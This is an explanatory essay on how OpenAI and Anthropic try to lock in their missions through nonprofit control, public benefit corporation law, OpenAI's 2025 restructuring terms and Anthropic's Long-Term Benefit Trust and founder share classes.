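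A charity states its purpose in its founding certificate. OpenAI's certificate of December 2015, attached to its California *Initial Registration Form* (2017), committed the nonprofit to funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public. OpenAI would also "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". A stricter clause "irrevocably dedicated" OpenAI's property to its purposes and barred any private person from ever benefiting from it. If OpenAI closed, any remaining assets had to go to another charity or to government.

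The directors could change the purpose more easily than they could take the assets. Under the bylaws, they were the charity's only members, so they elected the board and voted on changes to the certificate themselves. By April 2020 the purpose read "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), a protest by academics, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

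A charity's legal form affects how freely its directors or trustees can change its purpose. The trustees of a charitable trust usually need a court's permission. Under a doctrine called cy pres (roughly, "as near as possible"), a court generally grants permission only if the old purpose has become impossible or impractical, and then chooses a new purpose close to the original. The directors of a charitable corporation such as OpenAI have more freedom. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court wrote that the founder of such a corporation chooses "the far more flexible and adaptable principles of corporate law".

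That case shows how much room courts give the people who control a charity. Fred Kirby, who controlled a family foundation, secretly appointed his wife and children to it and removed his siblings from the board. For eleven years he had been its only member, although its certificate required at least three. The court agreed that he had violated the certificate but left him in place because he had neither harmed the foundation financially nor profited himself. It held that courts do not second-guess the wisdom of a charity's decisions. They will, however, step in against an act that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's goals or puts its assets at risk, because the corporation has no power to take such an action.

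Delaware law protects a charity's assets fairly well and its purpose against obvious threats, but it does little to determine who should control the charity. Not For Private Gain also relies on a rule that charities must use gifts for the purposes they were given for, even if they later amend their certificates of incorporation. OpenAI disputes that its early donations created an enforceable trust with that restriction.

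Since a charity has no shareholders, enforcement falls mainly to the attorney general. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises charities that hold assets there. When a charity plans to turn its business into a for-profit company, these officials can examine whether the deal gives the charity fair value and serves its purpose, and can go to court if they are not satisfied.

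### Blue Cross of California

State regulators learned to handle such deals in the 1990s, when many nonprofit hospitals and health insurers became for-profit. The closest precedent for OpenAI is Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit insurer that moved most of its private health coverage into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint. In 1993 Blue Cross sold 20% of WellPoint to the public, raising $517 million.

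California required nonprofits that converted to for-profit status to give the full value of their assets to charity, to repay the public for years of tax exemption. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that about 25 companies had already done so. But Blue Cross had moved its business without converting itself. *WellPoint Health Networks Inc* describes the long dispute this started over what Blue Cross owed.

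Blue Cross first offered to put $100 million into a charitable foundation. The state's Department of Corporations refused and hired its own consultants to value the company. It also required Blue Cross to dedicate its remaining 80% stake in WellPoint to charity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996). Blue Cross eventually gave all its assets, over $3.2 billion in cash and shares, to two new health foundations, 32 times its first offer (Consumer Reports, 2013). Phil Isenberg, a state legislator involved in the negotiations, told Governing it was "just preposterous" to think the executives were entitled to the money. WellPoint's general counsel said charity had benefited from the company's good performance.

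So the assets stayed charitable, and the public benefited from them. The California Endowment, one of the two foundations, still has more than $3 billion. But grants for clinics and other health work replaced the insurer's own purpose, and WellPoint's shareholders took control of the business.

Even the lock on assets works only if officials enforce it. Georgia approved a similar conversion in 1996, and The American Prospect compared it with California's and presented it as an example of how executives and investors can capture a charity's wealth. When Empire Blue Cross converted in New York, the legislature made the state itself the main beneficiary. In *The Common Law Power of the Legislature*, Horwitz and Fremont-Smith (2005) argue that the legislature had no power to do this. They add that the attorney general defended the state rather than the public's interest in the charitable assets.

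### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI stayed a pure charity for a little over three years, until the cost of computing power outgrew its donations. GPT-3, released in 2020, used more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). In 2019 the board created a for-profit company under the nonprofit and let investors and employees hold stakes in it, with capped returns.

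The economist Luigi Zingales has put the cap at 100 times the money invested, which would limit the return on a $10 million investment to $1 billion. Anything above an investor's cap belonged to the nonprofit. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, wrote at the time that if the company created as much value as it hoped, "all but a fraction is returned to the world".

All the locks held in 2019, at least on paper. The nonprofit transferred some of its assets to the new company in exchange for a capped stake, which an independent valuation set at fair market value, and the right to all returns above the caps. The company adopted the nonprofit's mission, and investors and staff signed agreements that the mission came before their returns. The nonprofit's board kept control. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests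 and the mission might conflict. OpenAI reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, so Microsoft, its main investor, had no right to it.

OpenAI now depended on investors for money and on employees for labour, and both groups would grow richer if the profit caps were removed.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and removed him and Brockman as directors. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with Altman. Microsoft hired him and Brockman to rebuild OpenAI's work there. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) says many of OpenAI's top researchers would probably have followed them. Altman returned to OpenAI within about a week, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

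The lock on control held fully in law. No investor could outvote the board or sue it for putting the mission before profit. But the law, which can stop a charity's property from being taken out of it, could not stop researchers and other staff from leaving, and a large competitor was ready to employ them.

The board could have refused to give way. OpenAI's purpose is to make AGI go well, and building AGI is only one way to do that, so a much smaller OpenAI might still have served that purpose. But most of the staff might then have done the same work at Microsoft, without a nonprofit overseeing them. Directors loyal to the mission could reasonably have disagreed about which outcome was worse.

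People also disagree about why the staff rebelled. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations told California's attorney general that employees had a financial stake in keeping OpenAI's profits high. OpenAI's lawyers replied that there was "zero support" for that claim. Motives are hard to prove, but staff paid in the company's equity have a reason to resist any use of the lock that would make the equity worthless.

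OpenAI says the nonprofit came out of the crisis "stronger than ever". It added five independent directors within months, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argues instead that OpenAI has clearly functioned as a for-profit since November 2023. The new board's next large decision, a plan to give up control of the company, supports Public Citizen's view.

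### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hold shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Much as at Blue Cross, the assets would stay charitable, but control would pass to the company and general good works would replace the nonprofit's original purpose. Press reports put the nonprofit's stake at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation.

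Not For Private Gain's letter of April 2025 set out the case against the plan. Its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The nonprofit exists to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and not to support good causes in general.
2. Control of a leading AI lab gives it more influence over how AGI turns out than any sum of money could buy.
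3. No sale price could therefore leave it as well placed to serve its purpose.
4. The plan did not even put a price on control, because the nonprofit would only swap the economic interest it already had for shares.

The letter compares the plan to a charity for safe nuclear development selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other charitable work.

The second premise is the weakest. After November 2023, it was doubtful how much the nonprofit's control was worth in practice, and a very large endowment can buy some influence. The newsletter Obsolete suggested that a truly independent nonprofit with $150 billion might serve the mission better by lobbying for binding safeguards on every lab. But the 501(h) formula caps lobbying spending at $1 million, which would make that difficult.

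OpenAI defended its plan to change its structure by pointing to competition. Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion in 2025, and Google $75 billion, while OpenAI could not offer investors or staff ordinary shares. OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join its recent funding rounds for this reason, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change of structure. It feared that AGI would otherwise end up with companies that had no charitable mission.

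In February 2025, Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, more than three times the $30 billion value that OpenAI was reportedly considering. OpenAI called the bid a sham intended to disrupt its fundraising, which it may well have been, but the bid still made the lower figure harder to defend.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice says this followed "engagement and prompting" by its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta. OpenAI then argued that the health-insurer cases were irrelevant because the nonprofit itself was not converting. Blue Cross was not converting in 1993 either, yet California still obtained the full value of its assets. OpenAI's argument about the statutes was stronger, because some of the actions its critics cited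 relied on a California law that covers only health facilities.

The retreat formally kept the nonprofit in control, but its mission could still be weakened. OpenAI still intended to remove the profit caps. Not For Private Gain also pointed out in a second letter that the new company's directors would have no duty to put the mission first unless its certificate of incorporation said so. They would have only the usual duty of a PBC's directors to balance the mission against other interests, whereas the capped-profit company's operating agreement had given the mission priority.

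### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on conditions set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a parallel Delaware statement.

**Choosing directors.** The Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or create other shares that vote on directors. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, notes that Class N is separate from the Foundation's ordinary shares, so the Foundation could sell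 all its ordinary shares and still appoint the board.

Shareholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation, which owns 26% of the shares, voted against a removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. If the Foundation sold its shares, it could still appoint directors but would find it harder to block their removal.

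**Safety decisions.** On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If skipping a safety test would let the company release a model a month earlier, the directors could not consider the extra revenue. On other matters, they may balance the mission against shareholders' interests. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain regrets that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where profit and the mission can also conflict.

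The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and a contract gives it an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. It can demand changes to a model or stop its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The chair, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers. The committee's authority comes partly from a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI had not published when the deal closed, so outsiders could not tell how far that authority extended.

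The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a material cut in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and an incomplete notice does not count. But the attorney general cannot veto these changes, and would have to persuade a court to block or at least delay the deal within about three weeks.

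The Foundation's board can also give up its Class N stock, and the memorandum limits that decision only by the directors' duties to the mission. Much therefore depends on who the directors are. When the deal closed, all of them except Kolter were also directors of the company. OpenAI had a year to add a second director who served only the Foundation, and it appointed Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as avoiding "fragmented governance". Critics reply that people who run the company will seldom use the Foundation's powers against it. Their review of the first year, the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), says the Foundation met only the minimum requirements for nonprofit control.

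The table draws on the comparison by Not For Private Gain.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's control | Runs the company | Votes of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors; can block unsafe releases |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Not mentioned, later uncapped | Uncapped |
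| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a warrant |
| Governance of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not reserved | Not reserved |
| Attorneys general | Oversee the nonprofit's management of the company | Almost no oversight of the company | Oversee the nonprofit's powers and enforce the agreed terms |

The attorneys general recovered a good deal of what the nonprofit would have lost under the December 2024 plan. But the nonprofit still lost day-to-day control of the company, its mission's priority on matters other than safety, and its special claim on AGI, all of which it had in 2019. Microsoft previously had no right to AGI, but Fortune reported that it now has access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI models, until 2032.

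### Was the price fair?

The Foundation also gave up its right to all profit above the caps. In return it received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest.

Whether this was a good exchange depends mostly on how likely OpenAI is to become enormously valuable. Suppose the caps entitled investors and staff to $1 trillion in total. OpenAI has not published the real figure, so this one is only for illustration. Ignoring the warrant, the two arrangements would compare as follows:

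| Value created | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $30.9 trillion | $29.9 trillion | $8 trillion |

The first row uses the nonprofit's reported 2% stake. The last uses a valuation that Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* derives from economist Anton Korinek's estimates of AGI's potential value. On these assumptions, the nonprofit does better with its 26% stake than under the caps if OpenAI creates less than about $1.35 trillion in value, and worse if it creates more. If the first and last rows were the only possible outcomes, the caps would have had the higher expected value if the last had more than about a 0.5% chance of happening.

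The warrant narrows the gap. At a $5 trillion valuation, it could bring the Foundation shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars, according to a report by The Information that Obsolete cites. OpenAI has not disclosed the warrant's full terms. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant, which pays nothing unless the company grows tenfold by a deadline, also gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed while it is responsible for deciding whether to halt a release.

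OpenAI's best reply is that the caps were worth little if they stopped it from raising the money it needed to succeed. Altman has also said that the caps made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not now that there are many companies. Obsolete finds this suspicious because the caps matter only if OpenAI does extraordinarily well, so investors who fought to remove them must have thought it could. The inference is fair, though some investors may simply have wanted ordinary shares that they could value and sell.

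The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who called the deal the greatest theft in human history, thinks the nonprofit's control alone should have entitled it to 20% to 40% of the company. This claim would have been stronger against the December 2024 plan than against the final deal, which let the Foundation keep part of its control. The company therefore owed the Foundation compensation only for the control the Foundation lost, which is very hard to value.

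Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal, and OpenAI says independent advisers assisted the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. California was more guarded. Its memorandum makes consent depend on the accuracy of OpenAI's statements, including that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Outsiders cannot check that claim without knowing the size of the caps and the terms of the warrant. In July 2026 Bracy reported that California's attorney general had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

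### OpenAI's changing mission statement

OpenAI also changed how it described its purpose in public. A charity must describe its mission in its annual tax return, and the programmer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026). In its early years OpenAI said it hoped to build AI "as part of a larger community" and to share its plans openly. It dropped both statements in 2018. By 2021 it said it would develop and responsibly deploy safe AI itself, rather than help the world build it. In 2022 it added that AI should "safely" benefit humanity.

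In its tax return for 2024, which became public in November 2025, OpenAI describes its mission only as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The statement no longer includes the word "safely" or an older promise that a need for financial return would not constrain OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that "safely" had appeared in every earlier return. This conflicts with Willison's dates, although OpenAI did refer to "safe" AI in the early returns.

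These changes are better evidence of how OpenAI wanted to present itself than of what it may legally do. The IRS can use the description when judging whether a charity should keep its tax exemption, but the certificate binds the directors, and it had used the short form of the mission since at least 2020. The attorneys general required the company to adopt the nonprofit's mission and to publish the OpenAI Charter, an older and more detailed statement of principles. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. According to Not For Private Gain, this promise does not legally bind the company because it is not in the company's certificate.

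### The case against locks

Founders write a charity's purpose when they know least about its work. In 2015 OpenAI's founders committed it to open source in its certificate of incorporation. Many people who worry about misuse now think it would be dangerous to release the most capable models for anyone to download. A strict commitment might have forced OpenAI to choose between following its certificate and protecting the public, but the words "when applicable" let it avoid that choice.

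Vague wording solves this problem but weakens the lock. Directors can cite "benefits all of humanity" equally well to justify building AGI quickly, before a less careful company does, or to justify stopping. Since courts will not second-guess a charity's judgment unless the threat to its goals is obvious, directors can do nearly anything they sincerely believe will help. A founder who wants the purpose to bind directors has to name particular acts, as the Charter does with its promise to stop competing, and accept that some of them will look foolish ten years later.

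Mission locks also cost money, though how much is disputed. OpenAI says investors turned it down because of its structure. But in October 2024, with the nonprofit still in control, McDonnell and Rozenshtein noted that investors wanted to put in more than the $6.5 billion OpenAI was asking for, at a valuation of $150 billion. Some of those investors had made their money conditional on a new structure, however, so the size of the round is weaker evidence than it appears that they accepted the old one. Zingales argues that capping returns at 100 times the investment hardly limits fundraising. OpenAI's need for capital has kept growing. Altman said on the day of the 2025 deal that a stock-market listing was "the most likely path", and the company filed confidentially for one in June 2026 (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*).

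A lock on control can protect bad directors as well as good ones. Nonprofit boards usually choose their own successors and have no shareholders who can vote them out. McDonnell and Rozenshtein accept that such a board may be self-interested, incompetent or wrong about what its mission requires. Yet they find the record of foundation-owned companies, which are common in Denmark, fairly encouraging. Most studies find that these companies perform about as well financially as ordinary ones, often with somewhat less risk. The evidence on whether they do more good for society is thinner but also leans in their favour. But none of these companies was racing to build AGI, and probably few have faced a competitor ready to hire almost their entire staff.

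A mission lock on one lab does not slow the others. If OpenAI's board halts a release and Google goes ahead with a similar model, the public may be no safer. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that governments could reduce this disadvantage by giving labs with stronger governance lighter regulation or a preference for public contracts, and by appointing a few directors themselves. They also warn that an unusual corporate structure could reassure regulators so much that they oversee the labs too loosely.

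## How for-profit labs try to protect a mission

OpenAI's operating company answers to a charity, but most AI labs do not. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group are parts of ordinary listed companies. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC). A body of outside trustees elects most of its board, and a single share gives its founders just over half of the votes on most other matters. Both arrangements became a concern for public investors when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026.

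### What Delaware law requires of a PBC

The Delaware Code requires directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects and the company's stated public benefit, but it does not rank these or set how much weight each should get.

The statute gives directors broad protection. Their decision about the balance satisfies their duties if they informed themselves, had no personal conflict of interest and did not do something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning company shares is not in itself a conflict, so a director with $1 billion of stock can usually vote on whether to delay a profitable product. Directors owe no duty to members of the public just because those people stand to gain from the company's purpose.

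Directors who strike the balance badly are unlikely to pay damages. Delaware lets companies shield directors from damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. For this purpose, a PBC director's failure to balance doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the director had a conflict of interest or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise.

Anthropic's listing made it far easier for shareholders to sue over the balance. In May 2026, when investors valued the company at $965 billion, plaintiffs needed a 2% stake, worth about $19 billion. Now they need only $2 million worth of shares, or about 24,100 shares at the $83 offering price that Anthropic (2026) announced, and they can pool their holdings. A few wealthy people who worry about AI risk could take Anthropic's board to court. A hedge fund that thinks the board is too cautious could also sue, because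 shareholders' profits are part of the balance. Either would generally need to have owned shares when the board made the decision, and the court would then judge the board by the lenient standard above.

A public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders every two years, but its board sets the objectives and standards for that report and assesses the results itself. The company does not have to publish the report or have an outsider certify it unless its certificate of incorporation or bylaws require this.

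Shareholders can vote to give up a company's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC). Under the 2017 Delaware Code, this took a two-thirds vote, whether the change came through an amendment or a merger, and dissenting shareholders could have a court set a fair price for their shares. Delaware repealed those rules in 2020, so the board can now propose an amendment and holders of a majority of the voting power can approve it, as with ordinary amendments. Founders who want a firmer commitment have to write a higher threshold into the certificate of incorporation.

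### A profitable but risky release

Suppose a lab expects a new model to earn $2 billion in its first three months. Its testers find that the model sometimes gives useful help to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen, and they ask for three months to build better safeguards. If the lab is a PBC, its directors:

- may delay the release and give up the $2 billion, even if they never expect to earn it back
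- may release the model now, if they have weighed the danger and think the benefits justify it
- must inform themselves, consider the people at risk as well as the shareholders, and keep anyone with a conflict of interest out of the decision
- need not put safety first or explain their choice to the public

A board that released the model without looking at the test results would lose the statute's protection, because its decision was not informed. It would probably keep that protection if it read the results and discussed them for an afternoon before releasing the model anyway.

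The directors of a charity with the same model would have to start from the charity's purpose. They could consider the $2 billion only as a means to that purpose, for example to pay for safety research, and no investor could sue them for giving it up. An attorney general could challenge them if they released the model mainly for the money. But courts defer to charity directors too, so directors who sincerely believed that an early release served humanity would probably win.

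A public benefit corporation (PBC) can also bind its directors more tightly than the statute does. On safety and security issues, the directors of OpenAI Group PBC may consider only the mission, so they would face nearly the same choice as the charity's directors.

Directors of an ordinary company could probably delay the release as well. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues that Delaware directors already have broad discretion to put safety first if they can plausibly defend it as good for the company's long-term value. That is not hard to do when the model might help start an epidemic, because being linked to one would hurt the company. Courts rarely second-guess such judgments, and a start-up can get its investors to agree in advance not to sue. If Weiss is right, PBC status mainly adds the freedom to give up profit for the public's benefit without having to argue that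 shareholders will eventually gain.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein also think benefit corporation status achieves little, but they worry about directors who care too much about profit. A benefit corporation can use its public purpose as a pretext, and its duties and disclosures will do little to stop it. They think who chooses the directors matters far more, and Anthropic redesigned that part of the structure.

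### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the Trust as the company's main innovation beyond the basic public benefit corporation form. The Trust has the same purpose as the company, and its power comes from a special class of stock.

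Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 for the company's listing, sets out the current terms of its trust. The trustees are meant to be independent, to have no financial interest in the company, and to know about fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The trust holds the only Class T share, which generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors but brings no profits and no vote on general shareholder matters.

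The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026). *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and one empty seat. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist.

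None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. Two earlier trustees had closer ties to the field, according to the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

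A trustee's lack of technical background may not be a defect, since a former central banker has practice in making unpopular decisions. But trustees who cannot judge a technical dispute for themselves have to rely on Anthropic's staff to explain it. Weiss calls this a competence problem rather than a conflict of interest. Outsiders may care more about safety than a founder does and still miss a danger that the founder, who knows the product, would notice.

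Accounts of the Trust's power differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the Trust chooses four of seven directors and can stop company decisions. But according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), Anthropic states in its filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The most likely way to reconcile the two is that the Trust acts through the directors it chooses. Trustees who objected to a release could urge those directors to vote against it, and replace them if they refused. loops found that Anthropic had to notify the Trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give the trustees time to act.

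In early October 2026 the Trust lacked a working majority on the board. One of its four board seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties under the certificate then in force, so for about five months management would have won any vote that split along those lines. An older post, *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, criticized the Trust for an earlier gap, when it had not filled another director's seat.

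### The founders' share

Anthropic now has five classes of stock, with the rights below according to its filing and Lichtenberg.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
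| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |

The single Class F share decides nearly every shareholder vote, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. The share is new, and The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before, and that the aim was to help insulate them from outside shareholders.

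Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without diluting the founders' 50.1% of the general vote. The founders can also give away most of their equity without losing that majority. At the time of the filing, each owned about 240 million Class A shares, and their combined shares made up roughly 10% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of Anthropic in total.

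However, a majority of the founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they don't, its votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so public shareholders could decide the outcome. For example, if Class A holders favour a proposal by 60% to 40%, the Class F votes also split 60% to 40%, and the proposal passes.

The founders lose control once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The Class F share then disappears, and the board splits into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Staggered terms slow a hostile takeover because a buyer cannot replace the whole board at one meeting. They also slow ordinary shareholders trying to remove directors who perform badly.

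### Who can change the Trust?

The Trust's power does not expire, but others can take it away. Before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, and criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details. On loops's reading, the certificate in force in early October did not let stockholders do this on their own. Anthropic could convert the Trust's stock into ordinary shares only with the consent of the Trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders. But loops presumed that the trust agreement, which was not public, let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust.

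Mowshowitz, who read the later filing closely, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees would presumably vote through their Class E stock, which carries voting rights only on certain matters.

On this reading, the Trust protects Anthropic's mission from outside investors much better than from the people who run the company. Public shareholders could not remove it by themselves, but the founders could if enough employees supported them. In 2023, OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated as CEO by preparing to leave for Microsoft. Many of Anthropic's employees own shares, so they could vote on removing the Trust.

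The founders' 50.1% would also be enough to win an ordinary shareholder vote to drop PBC status, unless Anthropic's certificate requires a larger majority. But the board would have to propose the change, and the Trust elects most of the board. The Trust can therefore protect PBC status as long as it keeps its powers.

Anthropic has also planned for the Trust losing its share. If the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, according to KSL. But the basic PBC form imposes only a duty to balance.

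### What public shareholders bought

In November 2026 investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares in Anthropic for about $93.5 billion. They own roughly 7% of the company. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that these investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

Anthropic's shareholders also have fewer boardroom protections than most shareholders. Because the Trust elects a majority of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. It has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. At the time of the filing, the members of a separate safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust appointed both to the board.

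Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that PBC status might lead some investors to discount the stock. The sale still went ahead, at a price that implied a value of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $965 billion in May, and the underwriters used their whole option to buy extra shares. Nobody can know how much the same business would have been worth with an ordinary corporate structure.

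Founder control is common in technology listings too. Lichtenberg cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 US technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures suggest that investors can do well without control, though strong companies are also better able to demand such terms. The figures don't show whether founders use their control to protect a mission.

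### Who enforces the Trust's purpose?

Few people could sue the trustees of Anthropic's Trust for neglecting AI safety. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* quotes a description of the trust agreement under which the company can enforce the Trust, as can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. It also raises the concern that investors could use this power to control the Trust. An independent person replied that such a clause is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the rules.

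That addresses the worry that investors will interfere too much, but not the worry that trustees will be too easy on Anthropic. Anthropic and its large, long-standing investors have little reason to sue trustees over that, and the description does not mention customers, the public or any government official.

The Trust is not publicly known to have blocked a release, removed a director or otherwise overruled management. Outsiders can see only that it has appointed directors. Trustees who agreed with management would leave the same public record as trustees who were unable to resist it, and a private warning might have changed a decision before anyone outside heard of it. Publishing the trust agreement would help, as would publishing a separate voting agreement that loops thinks could bind the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

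*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect evidence. It scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, compared with a median of 18%, and was the only company to describe in detail something close to a dedicated executive risk officer.

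Little of this can be credited to the Trust, because the study scored written commitments rather than conduct and did not test the effect of corporate form. Founders who worried enough about AI to set up a Trust would probably have written a more careful policy without one. The best company's score was also low, at 34%.

### Can money and staff override any structure?

Weiss uses the term "aligned structuring" for arrangements that divide control and profits so that a company puts the public interest first. Such an arrangement is worth encouraging, Weiss argues, only if it changes what the company does and does not cost so much capital and talent that society loses more than it gains. Weiss doubts that Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's former capped-profit structure passes. The main argument runs roughly as follows:

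1. An AI lab cannot survive without capital, computing power and skilled people.
2. Investors, large technology companies and founders control these things, whatever votes they hold.
3. They can threaten to withhold them if outside directors or trustees make a decision they dislike.
4. Trustees who care about the mission do not want the lab to fail, because the public might then be worse off.
5. They may therefore give way even when the law is on their side.

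OpenAI's board crisis fits this argument closely, and Anthropic is exposed to the same kind of pressure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the leases alone equal about six years of revenue. Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes, but Anthropic depends on both for computing power.

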